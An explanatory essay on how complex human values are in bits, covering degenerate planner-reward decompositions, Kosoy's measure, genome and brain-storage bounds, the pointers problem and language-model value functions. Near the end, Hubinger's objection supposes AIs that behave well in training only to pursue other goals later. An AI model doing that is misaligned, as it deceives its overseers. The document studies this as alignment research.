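A commenter on Kokotajlo's argument argued that many other pairs may be about as long as the correct one, so with N candidates in all, the correct pair has only about a 1 in N chance of being the shortest. Kokotajlo replied that similar complexity isn't equal complexity. A rival theory is usually a good theory with a twist added, so it is slightly longer, and a search for the simplest theory finds the good one first. This reply works for rivals made that way, but moving a rule from the planner to the reward doesn't add anything to the theory.

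Simplicity can still rule out some explanations. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a man says he wants to help the poor but gives little, gives conspicuously and gives to ineffective causes. It is simpler to assume that he wants other people to think he cares than to assume that he does care and has three separate biases, and many people would accept the simpler explanation. But Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity isn't enough in general. He expects the simplest account of a person's behaviour to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward, so people would have to debate which parts an AI should respect.

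### Human judgement as background knowledge

People can usually tell a mistake from a preference easily. If Mina pours salt into her coffee and pulls a face, everyone at the table knows she meant to add sugar. Armstrong argues that the distinction seems simple because humans share a theory of mind, an evolved ability to interpret one another. In Armstrong's example, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of lightning to a human, but to a mind without our instincts it is much more complex than electromagnetism.

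The conditional complexity K(pair | π, human theory of mind) could be small even if K(pair | π) is large. Apart from small terms, the difference can't be larger than the complexity of the theory of mind. Armstrong thinks this complexity is high, because abilities that feel effortless to people are often hard to program. He argues that an AI could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude that people are fully rational, and that "It would not be wrong."

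However, a complete policy already contains a lot of information about human judgement. It includes what Mina would say if someone asked whether the salt was a mistake. If the policy also covers the other people at the table, it includes their answers too. One reader of the exchange therefore suggested looking for pairs that fit statements such as "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now".

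Armstrong replied that statements are also behaviour, and that an observer needs a reason to believe them. In the second degenerate pair, Mina wants to do exactly what she does, including saying that the salt was a mistake. We could still specify the split in few bits if we add a rule telling the AI how to ask people about their mistakes and when to believe their answers. The rule would have to specify the wording and order of the questions, since these can change the answers, and the AI would need to know what the words mean. None of this requires a separate description of human theory of mind, so it might take far fewer bits.

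### Choosing assumptions

Mindermann and Armstrong call the extra information a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the planner or the reward that observation alone can't justify. People often agree about who is being irrational, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share some of these assumptions. They hope a small set of these assumptions will be enough for an AI to infer the rest from data.

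Banning the degenerate pairs isn't enough. Armstrong estimated in the exchange that two bits would rule out all three, but said that slightly less degenerate pairs would take their place. Excluding all of those as well would amount to specifying the right pair by hand.

An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers some more general restrictions:

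- A limit on the complexity of the reward allows the first degenerate pair, whose reward is zero. A limit on the complexity of the planner allows the other two.
- Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out all three, but allows mixtures. Mina could follow a rule blindly on weekdays and want to do exactly what she does at weekends.
- Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. The first degenerate pair runs about as fast as the policy. The second might have to run the policy once for each possible action, but the planner can avoid this by recognising the form of the reward and running the policy directly.

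If the reasonable pair is d bits longer than the shortest pair, up to about 2^d other pairs could be at least as short. Excluding them one at a time is impractical for large d. But the equation for K(pair) implies that about d bits are enough to identify the reasonable pair given the policy, so a good assumption doesn't need to be long.

The most common assumption in practice is noisy rationality. It fixes the planner by making the probability of an action rise exponentially with its value, so people make more mistakes when less is at stake. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to measure how strongly a system pursues a known utility function or one from a set of candidates. The assumption adds little complexity, since specifying it takes only a short formula and a noise level.

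The disadvantage is that the method builds people's consistent mistakes into the reward function. Suppose the model gives Mina a 5 percent chance of ordering soup by accident. If she orders it on ten nights when she is tired, the probability that all ten orders were accidents is about one in 10 trillion. The method will instead assign soup a high reward when she is tired, and her estimated values will include a bias.

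In *The learning theoretic agenda*, a research plan for a mathematical theory of agents, Kosoy (2023) suggests recognising such biases by the fact that people often change irrational behaviour once they learn about it. We could therefore count a habit as a mistake if the person would give it up after finding out about it. We would then need to state only one test to sort all 200 of Mina's rules. But the participants in Slovic and Tversky's study sometimes changed their minds because of the argument they heard, so the test's result may depend on who explains the habit and how.

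Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from the appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Alice plays poker against Bob. She has a full house and will win unless Bob has four tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, infers from his confidence that he has the tens, and wants to flatter him by letting him win.

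Alice's call fits both explanations equally well, but each implies a different algorithm. One estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above 50 percent, while the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below 50 percent. We could tell which one Alice uses if we could read her algorithm and knew what its variables stood for. The variables in a brain aren't labelled, so an estimate of complexity would also have to include the bits needed to interpret them.

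### Kosoy's measure

Kosoy disagrees with Mindermann and Armstrong and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function if the agent is capable enough. In a simplified version of Kosoy's measure, each utility function U gets a score for how well it explains a policy π:

score(U) = min K(π′) − K(U),

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. A utility function scores well if it is short but hard to serve as well as π does. The best candidates for the agent's utility function are those with the highest scores.

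In an example with invented figures, a program needs a million bits to win as often as a strong chess player, and 1.2 million to copy her exact moves, including her mistakes. Only programs that choose a move in a reasonable time count. The scores are then roughly as follows.

| Candidate utility function | Its length in bits | Shortest policy that does as well | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 995,000 |
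| Make exactly the moves she makes | 1,200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 |
| Nothing matters | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Lose | 5,000 | about 0 | −5,000 |

The measure rules out degenerate explanations of the player's policy. A utility function that rewards copying her is as long as the policy itself, and one that gives every outcome the same value is satisfied equally well by any policy. The measure also rules out the opposite of her real goal, because a program that resigns immediately would lose more reliably than she does.

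This doesn't contradict Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, which allows any planner, because Kosoy adds an assumption. Under Kosoy's measure, an agent has a goal only if it is good at achieving it. That assumption is normative, though it seems reasonable for a strong chess player.

The measure is worse at separating her goal from her mistakes. Suppose we add to "win" a wish to make exactly the mistakes she makes, which takes another 200,000 bits. The shortest policy that serves the new utility function as well as she does also grows by about 200,000 bits, so the score stays at 995,000. On these figures, the measure shows that winning is part of what she wants, but not whether she also wants to make her mistakes. It leaves Mina's 200 rules unsorted for the same reason.

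The example depends on the limit on running time. Without it, a short program could find the best moves by searching every possible game, and "win" would score almost nothing. More generally, in a finite environment that we know completely, an optimal policy is at most a constant longer than its utility function, so no score can be much above zero. Kosoy's version has no time limit, but it uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives some probability to every computable environment and more to simpler ones. No program can compute this prior, so the optimal policy for a short utility function can still be very long.

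Kosoy expects the method to identify a utility function only for agents with very high scores, and notes that there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock. Even for perfect agents, it is unclear how much the policy reveals about the utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is optimal for two utility functions, each is a positive affine transformation of the other around any given history. According to a later note on the page, the conjecture is false as stated, but other versions might be true.

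Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity and on a search through every possible utility function. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a rough substitute that counts a reward function as simple if it is sparse, meaning it rewards only a few steps. They generated 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for sparse reward functions from random ones. The classifier's most useful feature was whether the policy kept the agent in the same state, which random policies did more often.

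Sparsity is easier to work with than program length, but a reward can be simple by one measure and not the other. A reward of −1 for every step except those that reach the goal takes only one line of code but isn't sparse. A sparse reward could depend on a single event, such as a broken promise, that takes a very long program to recognise.

Any method that favours short utility functions may also underestimate the complexity of human values. *PreDCA* explains an alignment method that Kosoy based on a similar measure. In the comments, one reader compares two candidates for what people want. The first is happiness defined by certain chemical states in the brain. The second is what people would value if they were much wiser, which wouldn't include keeping everyone's brain happy in a vat. Ordinary human behaviour might serve both about equally well, in which case the method would favour the first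 because it is shorter. If the second took 100 more bits, the method would assign the first 2^100 times the probability.

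## Checking published estimates of the complexity of values

Published figures relevant to the complexity of human values range from about 500 bytes to thousands of terabytes. Most are compatible, because they measure different objects or exclude different background knowledge from the count. Only Yudkowsky's claim is a lower bound on values themselves, and it is not quantified.

### A utility function without access to people

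Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI's utility function over all the futures a powerful AI could bring about. He does not treat any description of people as background. The tolerance for error is generous, since Arbital mentions achieving 90 percent, or even 20 percent, of the potential value. The figure of 1,000 bytes in his examples is an illustration, not an estimate.

Besides listing things people value, he contrasts values with factual reasoning. Natural selection made our ancestors good at finding fruit and recognising poisonous snakes, and their descendants could also work out how planets move. He thinks this happened because factual reasoning has a simple core, which includes preferring hypotheses that are simple and fit the evidence. If values have no such core, an AI that acts well on a varied set of moral problems could still fail on the next one.

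One way to test whether human values have a simple core is to have a program predict people's answers to a long series of yes-or-no questions about what they want. If the program gives each prediction a 90 percent probability and is right 90 percent of the time, recording 1,000 answers with the help of its predictions takes about 470 bits instead of 1,000. If there is a simple core, the number of bits needed per answer should fall towards zero as the program learns from earlier answers, and otherwise it should stay high.

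Yudkowsky imagines a conversation of this kind, in which programmers try to explain worthwhile happiness to an AI. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. The AI learns something from each correction that it couldn't have inferred from the previous ones. But Yudkowsky invented the conversation, so it illustrates what it would be like if values had no core and isn't evidence that they have none.

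### An AI that can consult people

An AI that can observe people and ask them questions might need only a pointer to a person and a rule for getting from that person to her values. Picking out one person among 8 billion takes 33 bits, and most of the difficulty is in the rule. One of Yudkowsky's examples of such a "meta" approach is coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer.

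The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, quotes another Arbital page, which says that such a rule could plausibly be much shorter than a direct description of human values, but that every formal proposal as of 2017 had quickly failed. A small K(values | people) is therefore a conjecture, since nobody has written a program that would establish a small upper bound. Even if the conjecture is right, it doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim, because a full description of people could be enormous.

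A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that the exact complexity matters much. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, we still wouldn't be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification. Yudkowsky replied that complexity also affects limited tasks, such as getting an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars. If a simple test could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones for tasks like this, developers could build a useful AI without a full account of human values. But limiting the task changes the options being ranked, and we can infer little about the larger set of options from a complexity bound for the smaller one.

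### The genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits, so the genome takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes uncompressed. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a post on LessWrong, uses the genome to set an upper bound on the complexity of values:

1. With unlimited computing power, we could simulate people from the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to feed them, and some data about biochemistry and the Earth. The post puts the total at roughly 10 gigabytes.
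2. We could then simulate whole societies for as long as we liked.
3. By studying the simulated people, we could eventually work out human values to any precision.

The third step needs a rule for separating values from biases, which behaviour alone doesn't provide. But if a suitable rule exists, even one several thousand bits long would be negligible compared with 6.2 billion bits.

A larger problem is that the simulated societies would have their own languages, religions and histories. The post's author accepts this and limits the bound to values that don't depend on social context. To bound the complexity of Mina's values, we would have to add a description of her upbringing or take her upbringing as given. The 775-megabyte figure also leaves out the description of a working cell and the laws of physics, though a genome does nothing without them.

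The post's author suggests that the bound might also be 10 to 100 times too high, partly because most of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins seems to have little effect. Reproducing that DNA exactly would take many bits, but the simulation needs only a genome that produces the same kind of person, so a short repeating pattern could replace any part that does nothing.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky, because he excludes methods that need an unrealistic amount of computing power. The post acknowledges that the simulation might be beyond even a superhuman AI.

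Alex Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in July 2022 that the genome can't easily specify values directly. The brain learns concepts such as fairness after birth, and the genome has no obvious way to refer to the place in the brain where a learned concept ends up. Turner concludes that the genome encodes fairly simple machinery, such as the brain's learning systems and their settings, and that this machinery produces people's values and biases. On this view, the genome limits how complex the learning program can be, but a person's values also depend on the data the program learns from.

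*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory, a broader account of values that Turner developed with Quintin Pope. Twin studies find large genetic effects. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern cites a review of thousands of traits in which genetic differences accounted for an average of about half the variation and shared family environment for 17 percent.

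However, heritability concerns differences between people and doesn't measure how many bits of anyone's values are in the genome. For example, a gene with two versions could make people more or less fond of novelty. Many of their preferences about food, travel and work would then be partly heritable, but recording which version someone has takes only one bit. Turner's view therefore seems compatible with high heritability, as long as genetic differences can change how people learn.

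Gwern's figures also help estimate how far one person differs from a typical human. A common type of genetic test covers about 500,000 places where people's DNA often differs, with three possible results at each. Recording all the results takes at most 792,000 bits, or about 100 kilobytes. This is far less than the whole genome takes because the background now includes a typical genome. The 100 kilobytes leave out rare variants and everything Mina has learned.

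### A reading list for a cautious AI

The same LessWrong post gives a second estimate, a rough guess that an AI would need 10^8 to 10^12 bytes of information about people at the start to learn the rest safely by observing them and asking questions. This estimate covers only the starting information. The author suspects that a full account of human values in a usable format would be vast.

The low end is based partly on the fact that zookeepers keep animals alive without simulating their biology. Ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine contain roughly 100 megabytes. The high end is a hundred such books on each of a hundred subjects, including medicine, sociology and ecology, which would take about 100 gigabytes, or perhaps a terabyte with plenty of illustrations.

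Most of this information is about how to keep people alive and well. The amount that must be supplied also depends heavily on what the AI already has. If it has a library of 100 million books, naming any 10,000 of them takes about 147,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, which is less than a five-millionth of 100 gigabytes. The author similarly suggests that developers might supply much of the material as a bibliography, together with some way for the AI to interpret the books.

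### Brain storage

A complete copy of Mina's brain, running in a simulated body, would be a program for her whole policy. It would include her memories of school and her ability to ride a bicycle as well as her values.

Gwern reports estimates of the storage such a copy would need, from a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. They depend on the level of detail:

- The connections between brain regions take about 30 megabytes.
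- A network of 10^11 neurons with 10^15 connections, at 8 bytes per connection, takes 8,000 terabytes.
- A record of every molecule takes about 3 × 10^14 terabytes.

The largest figure is about 10^19 times the smallest. Gwern considers the network of neurons the most likely level of detail. If that much detail is enough to reproduce Mina's behaviour, 8,000 terabytes is an upper bound on the complexity of her policy, given a program that simulates neurons and a body. The true complexity could be much lower, because the figure assumes no compression.

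Tests of memory give far smaller numbers. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that people retain about 1.2 bits per second while reading. Over 70 years, with 16 waking hours a day, that is 1.8 billion bits. Tests with pictures gave 3.4 billion bits. A combined estimate that allows for forgetting was 1.4 billion bits, or 175 megabytes, about 46 million times less than the figure for the network of neurons. These tests don't measure skills such as keeping one's balance, so the estimate isn't an upper bound on the complexity of a policy.

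These figures are a poor guide to the complexity of values, because values may account for a very small part of the total. Gwern points out that other primates and whales can have about as many neurons as people do, which suggests that much of the brain handles basic tasks such as vision and movement. He also notes that AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go better than any human, takes up roughly 300 megabytes. If a champion's knowledge of Go took up the same space, it would fill 0.00003 percent of a brain that stored 1,000 terabytes.

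Given a rule for reading values from a brain, the 8,000 terabytes would also be an upper bound on the complexity of Mina's values, but the bound is too loose to be useful. Even an arbitrary utility function over a trillion outcomes, with utilities rounded to hundredths, would take less than a terabyte to store.

### Values that refer to a person's own concepts

The AI researcher John Wentworth pointed out that people value things as they appear in their own model of the world, and he called this the pointers problem. For example, Mina wants her mother to be happy, but she can't observe happiness directly. Happiness is a variable in her model that she infers from what her mother says and does. *The pointers problem distilled* adds that people can also care about beings they don't know exist.

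Mina's verdicts on possible outcomes are easy to confuse with her utility function, but her verdicts depend on what she can see, while her utility function depends on how things really are. An AI that maximised her verdicts could leave her mother miserable as long as Mina never found out. Given access to Mina, a program that returns her verdicts can be very short. A program for her utility function also has to identify the right variable in her model and match it to something in the world.

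A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on which concepts' definitions are left out of the count. Suppose Mina's utility is a weighted sum of 40 things, about the number on Frankena's list, and her model contains 100,000 labelled concepts, roughly the largest vocabulary that Gwern thinks people have. Naming each of the 40 takes 16.6 bits, and giving its weight to the nearest hundredth takes another 6.7, for a total of about 930 bits.

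If the concepts aren't given in advance, the program also has to define them. Gwern cites an estimate by Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) that a speaker's knowledge of word meanings takes about 12 million bits, with a plausible range from 0.55 million to 40 million. Adding this raises the total from 930 bits to about 12 million, although Mina's values haven't changed. The program might need fewer bits, because it has to define only the 40 concepts and any others they depend on.

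The program could also need more bits. An AI can know what a word means without knowing which arrangements of atoms it applies to. Yudkowsky also argues that many words on Frankena's list cover both valuable and worthless versions of the same thing. If "friendship" in Mina's model includes friendship with an actor paid to pretend, the program needs extra bits to exclude that case. Some of her concepts may refer to nothing. If she wants her grandmother's spirit to approve of her cooking and there are no spirits, the program has to specify what, if anything, should count instead.

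Small errors in this matching may have serious consequences. *The Pointers Problem*, a follow-up to Wentworth's post, argues from Goodhart's law (a measure tends to become unreliable once someone optimises for it) that an approximate value function is almost never good enough for an AI to optimise. Even a perfect model of a human judge could lead the AI to outcomes that look good to people but aren't.

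### Asking a language model

Barnett argued in 2023 that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 had made it much easier to specify human values, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a reasonable answer. He expected its successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person, which he thought would provide an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising this function.

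This is an upper bound on K(verdicts | GPT-4), where the verdicts are as accurate as an ordinary person's and cover only outcomes that someone can describe to the model. The program only has to send the model a description of the outcome and a request to judge how good it is. A 200-character request takes 1,600 bits.

If the model isn't given, the program has to include it, so the upper bound is far higher. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Barnett's argument is therefore compatible with a large K(values), but it doesn't give a lower bound.

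In a reply in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky repeated the distinction from his 2024 note between an AI predicting what people want and wanting it too. He wrote that the more complex the thing developers need to get into an AI's preferences, the harder and more dangerous the task. He compared progress in prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had never said Yudkowsky expected prediction to be hard for a superintelligence. His own claim was about having an explicit function that people can use, which an AI's private understanding of human values doesn't provide.

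Another participant objected that it also takes very few bits to tell an AI to phone a random person and ask what is good. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, as many as it takes to pick out one person among 8 billion. Others replied that the comparison is unfair, because a person on the phone would be slow and lack context, whereas developers could build a language model into the AI. This seems right, but it concerns how useful the background is, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

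The most important objection to how these estimates are used comes from Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. He argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to point to, including those we don't want. If training favours simple goals, the result depends on how complex human values are compared with other goals.

Suppose that, given a weak model, human values take 500 bits and the goal of predicting text takes 450. A better model might reduce these to 150 and 100. Human values now take less than a third as many bits, but if each goal is weighted by 2^-K, the prediction goal is still 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely. Hubinger thinks prediction is substantially easier to point to than human values. He also worries about AIs with other long-term goals, which might behave well in training only so they can pursue those goals later. An estimate of K(values | model) can't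 show which goal is more likely without similar estimates for the rival goals.

The participants also disagreed about how accurate the function has to be. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human-level moral judgement, and notes that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay was about the judgements "you would make". The argument from Goodhart's law suggests a much higher standard. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues for a lower one on the grounds that a few essentials matter far more than everything else. Its guess is that even bad parents are right about 90 percent of what matters in raising children, and that at 99.9 percent the difference is between good parents and perfect ones.

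How long the description must be probably depends on what the AI does with the function. A parent who misjudges 0.1 percent of cases will rarely encounter them, but an AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome may end up choosing exactly those cases. An AI that stays close to familiar situations could therefore manage with a shorter description than one that searches widely.

### How many bits a trained model needs

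*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* measured how little information is enough to adapt a trained model to a task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues, who carried out the work, counted the length of a Python program that uses the model, including any data inside it. They treated the model and the standard Python libraries as free. They built the programs in three ways:

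- The shortest programs contain a prompt with a few examples.
- Longer ones contain compressed training examples. The program uses the model to decompress them, then trains the model on them.
- The longest contain extra parameters to add to the model.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of Olmo3-32B on school mathematics problems from below 30 percent to 72.2 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent. On instruction following, all three models tested reached their best scores with programs of about 1.25 megabytes.

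These are upper bounds on the complexity of a policy, because each program determines how the model responds. They don't estimate the complexity of human preferences. The instruction-following test comes closest, but it covers only requirements that a program can check, such as the length of an answer. The scores are also averages over many problems, so a program can score well and still fail badly on a few, and those failures might matter most for human values.

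The study also shows how bits can move into the background. The figures above are for models that had been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be assistants. At that stage, Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score in mathematics. After the further training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no improvement, because the missing bits were now in the model's parameters. Part of the reduction may simply be due to the further training including examples from the same mathematics and instruction-following datasets.

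We can get a similar bound for actual preferences from the summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues. Their reward models learned from about 93,000 pairs of summaries, and it takes one bit per pair to record which summary people preferred. Given the starting model, the text of the pairs, the training code and the random numbers, these labels determine the trained reward model. Its complexity relative to that background is therefore at most about 93,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. The bound is higher if we also count the text of the pairs. The reward model covers only summaries of forum posts, and it predicts people's preferences imperfectly.

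### The estimates compared

| Claim | Object | Background assumed | Kind of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No short goal is good enough | An AI's utility function | No description of people | Lower, with no figure |
| A pointer to people is enough | An AI's utility function | People it can observe and ask | Conjectured upper, with no working program |
| Genome: 775 MB | Inherited part of what generates behaviour | Cells, physics and a normal upbringing | Upper |
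| Reading list: 10^8 to 10^12 bytes | What an AI needs to start learning values | Ability to understand the books | Rough guess |
| Brain copy: 8,000 TB | A person's whole policy | A simulator for neurons and a body | Upper, if this much detail is enough |
| Memory tests: 175 MB | What a person remembers | Ability to read and recognise pictures | Estimate, not a bound |
| 40 weighted concepts: 930 bits | A simplified utility function | The person's own concepts | Upper, for an invented example |
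| Asking GPT-4: 1,600 bits | Verdicts on described outcomes | GPT-4 | Upper, at roughly human accuracy |
| Adapting Olmo3-32B: 4,358 bits | A policy for school mathematics | The trained model and Python libraries | Upper, at 72.2 percent accuracy |
| Preference labels: 93,000 bits | A reward function for summaries | Starting model, text of the pairs, training code and random numbers | Upper, at the trained model's accuracy |
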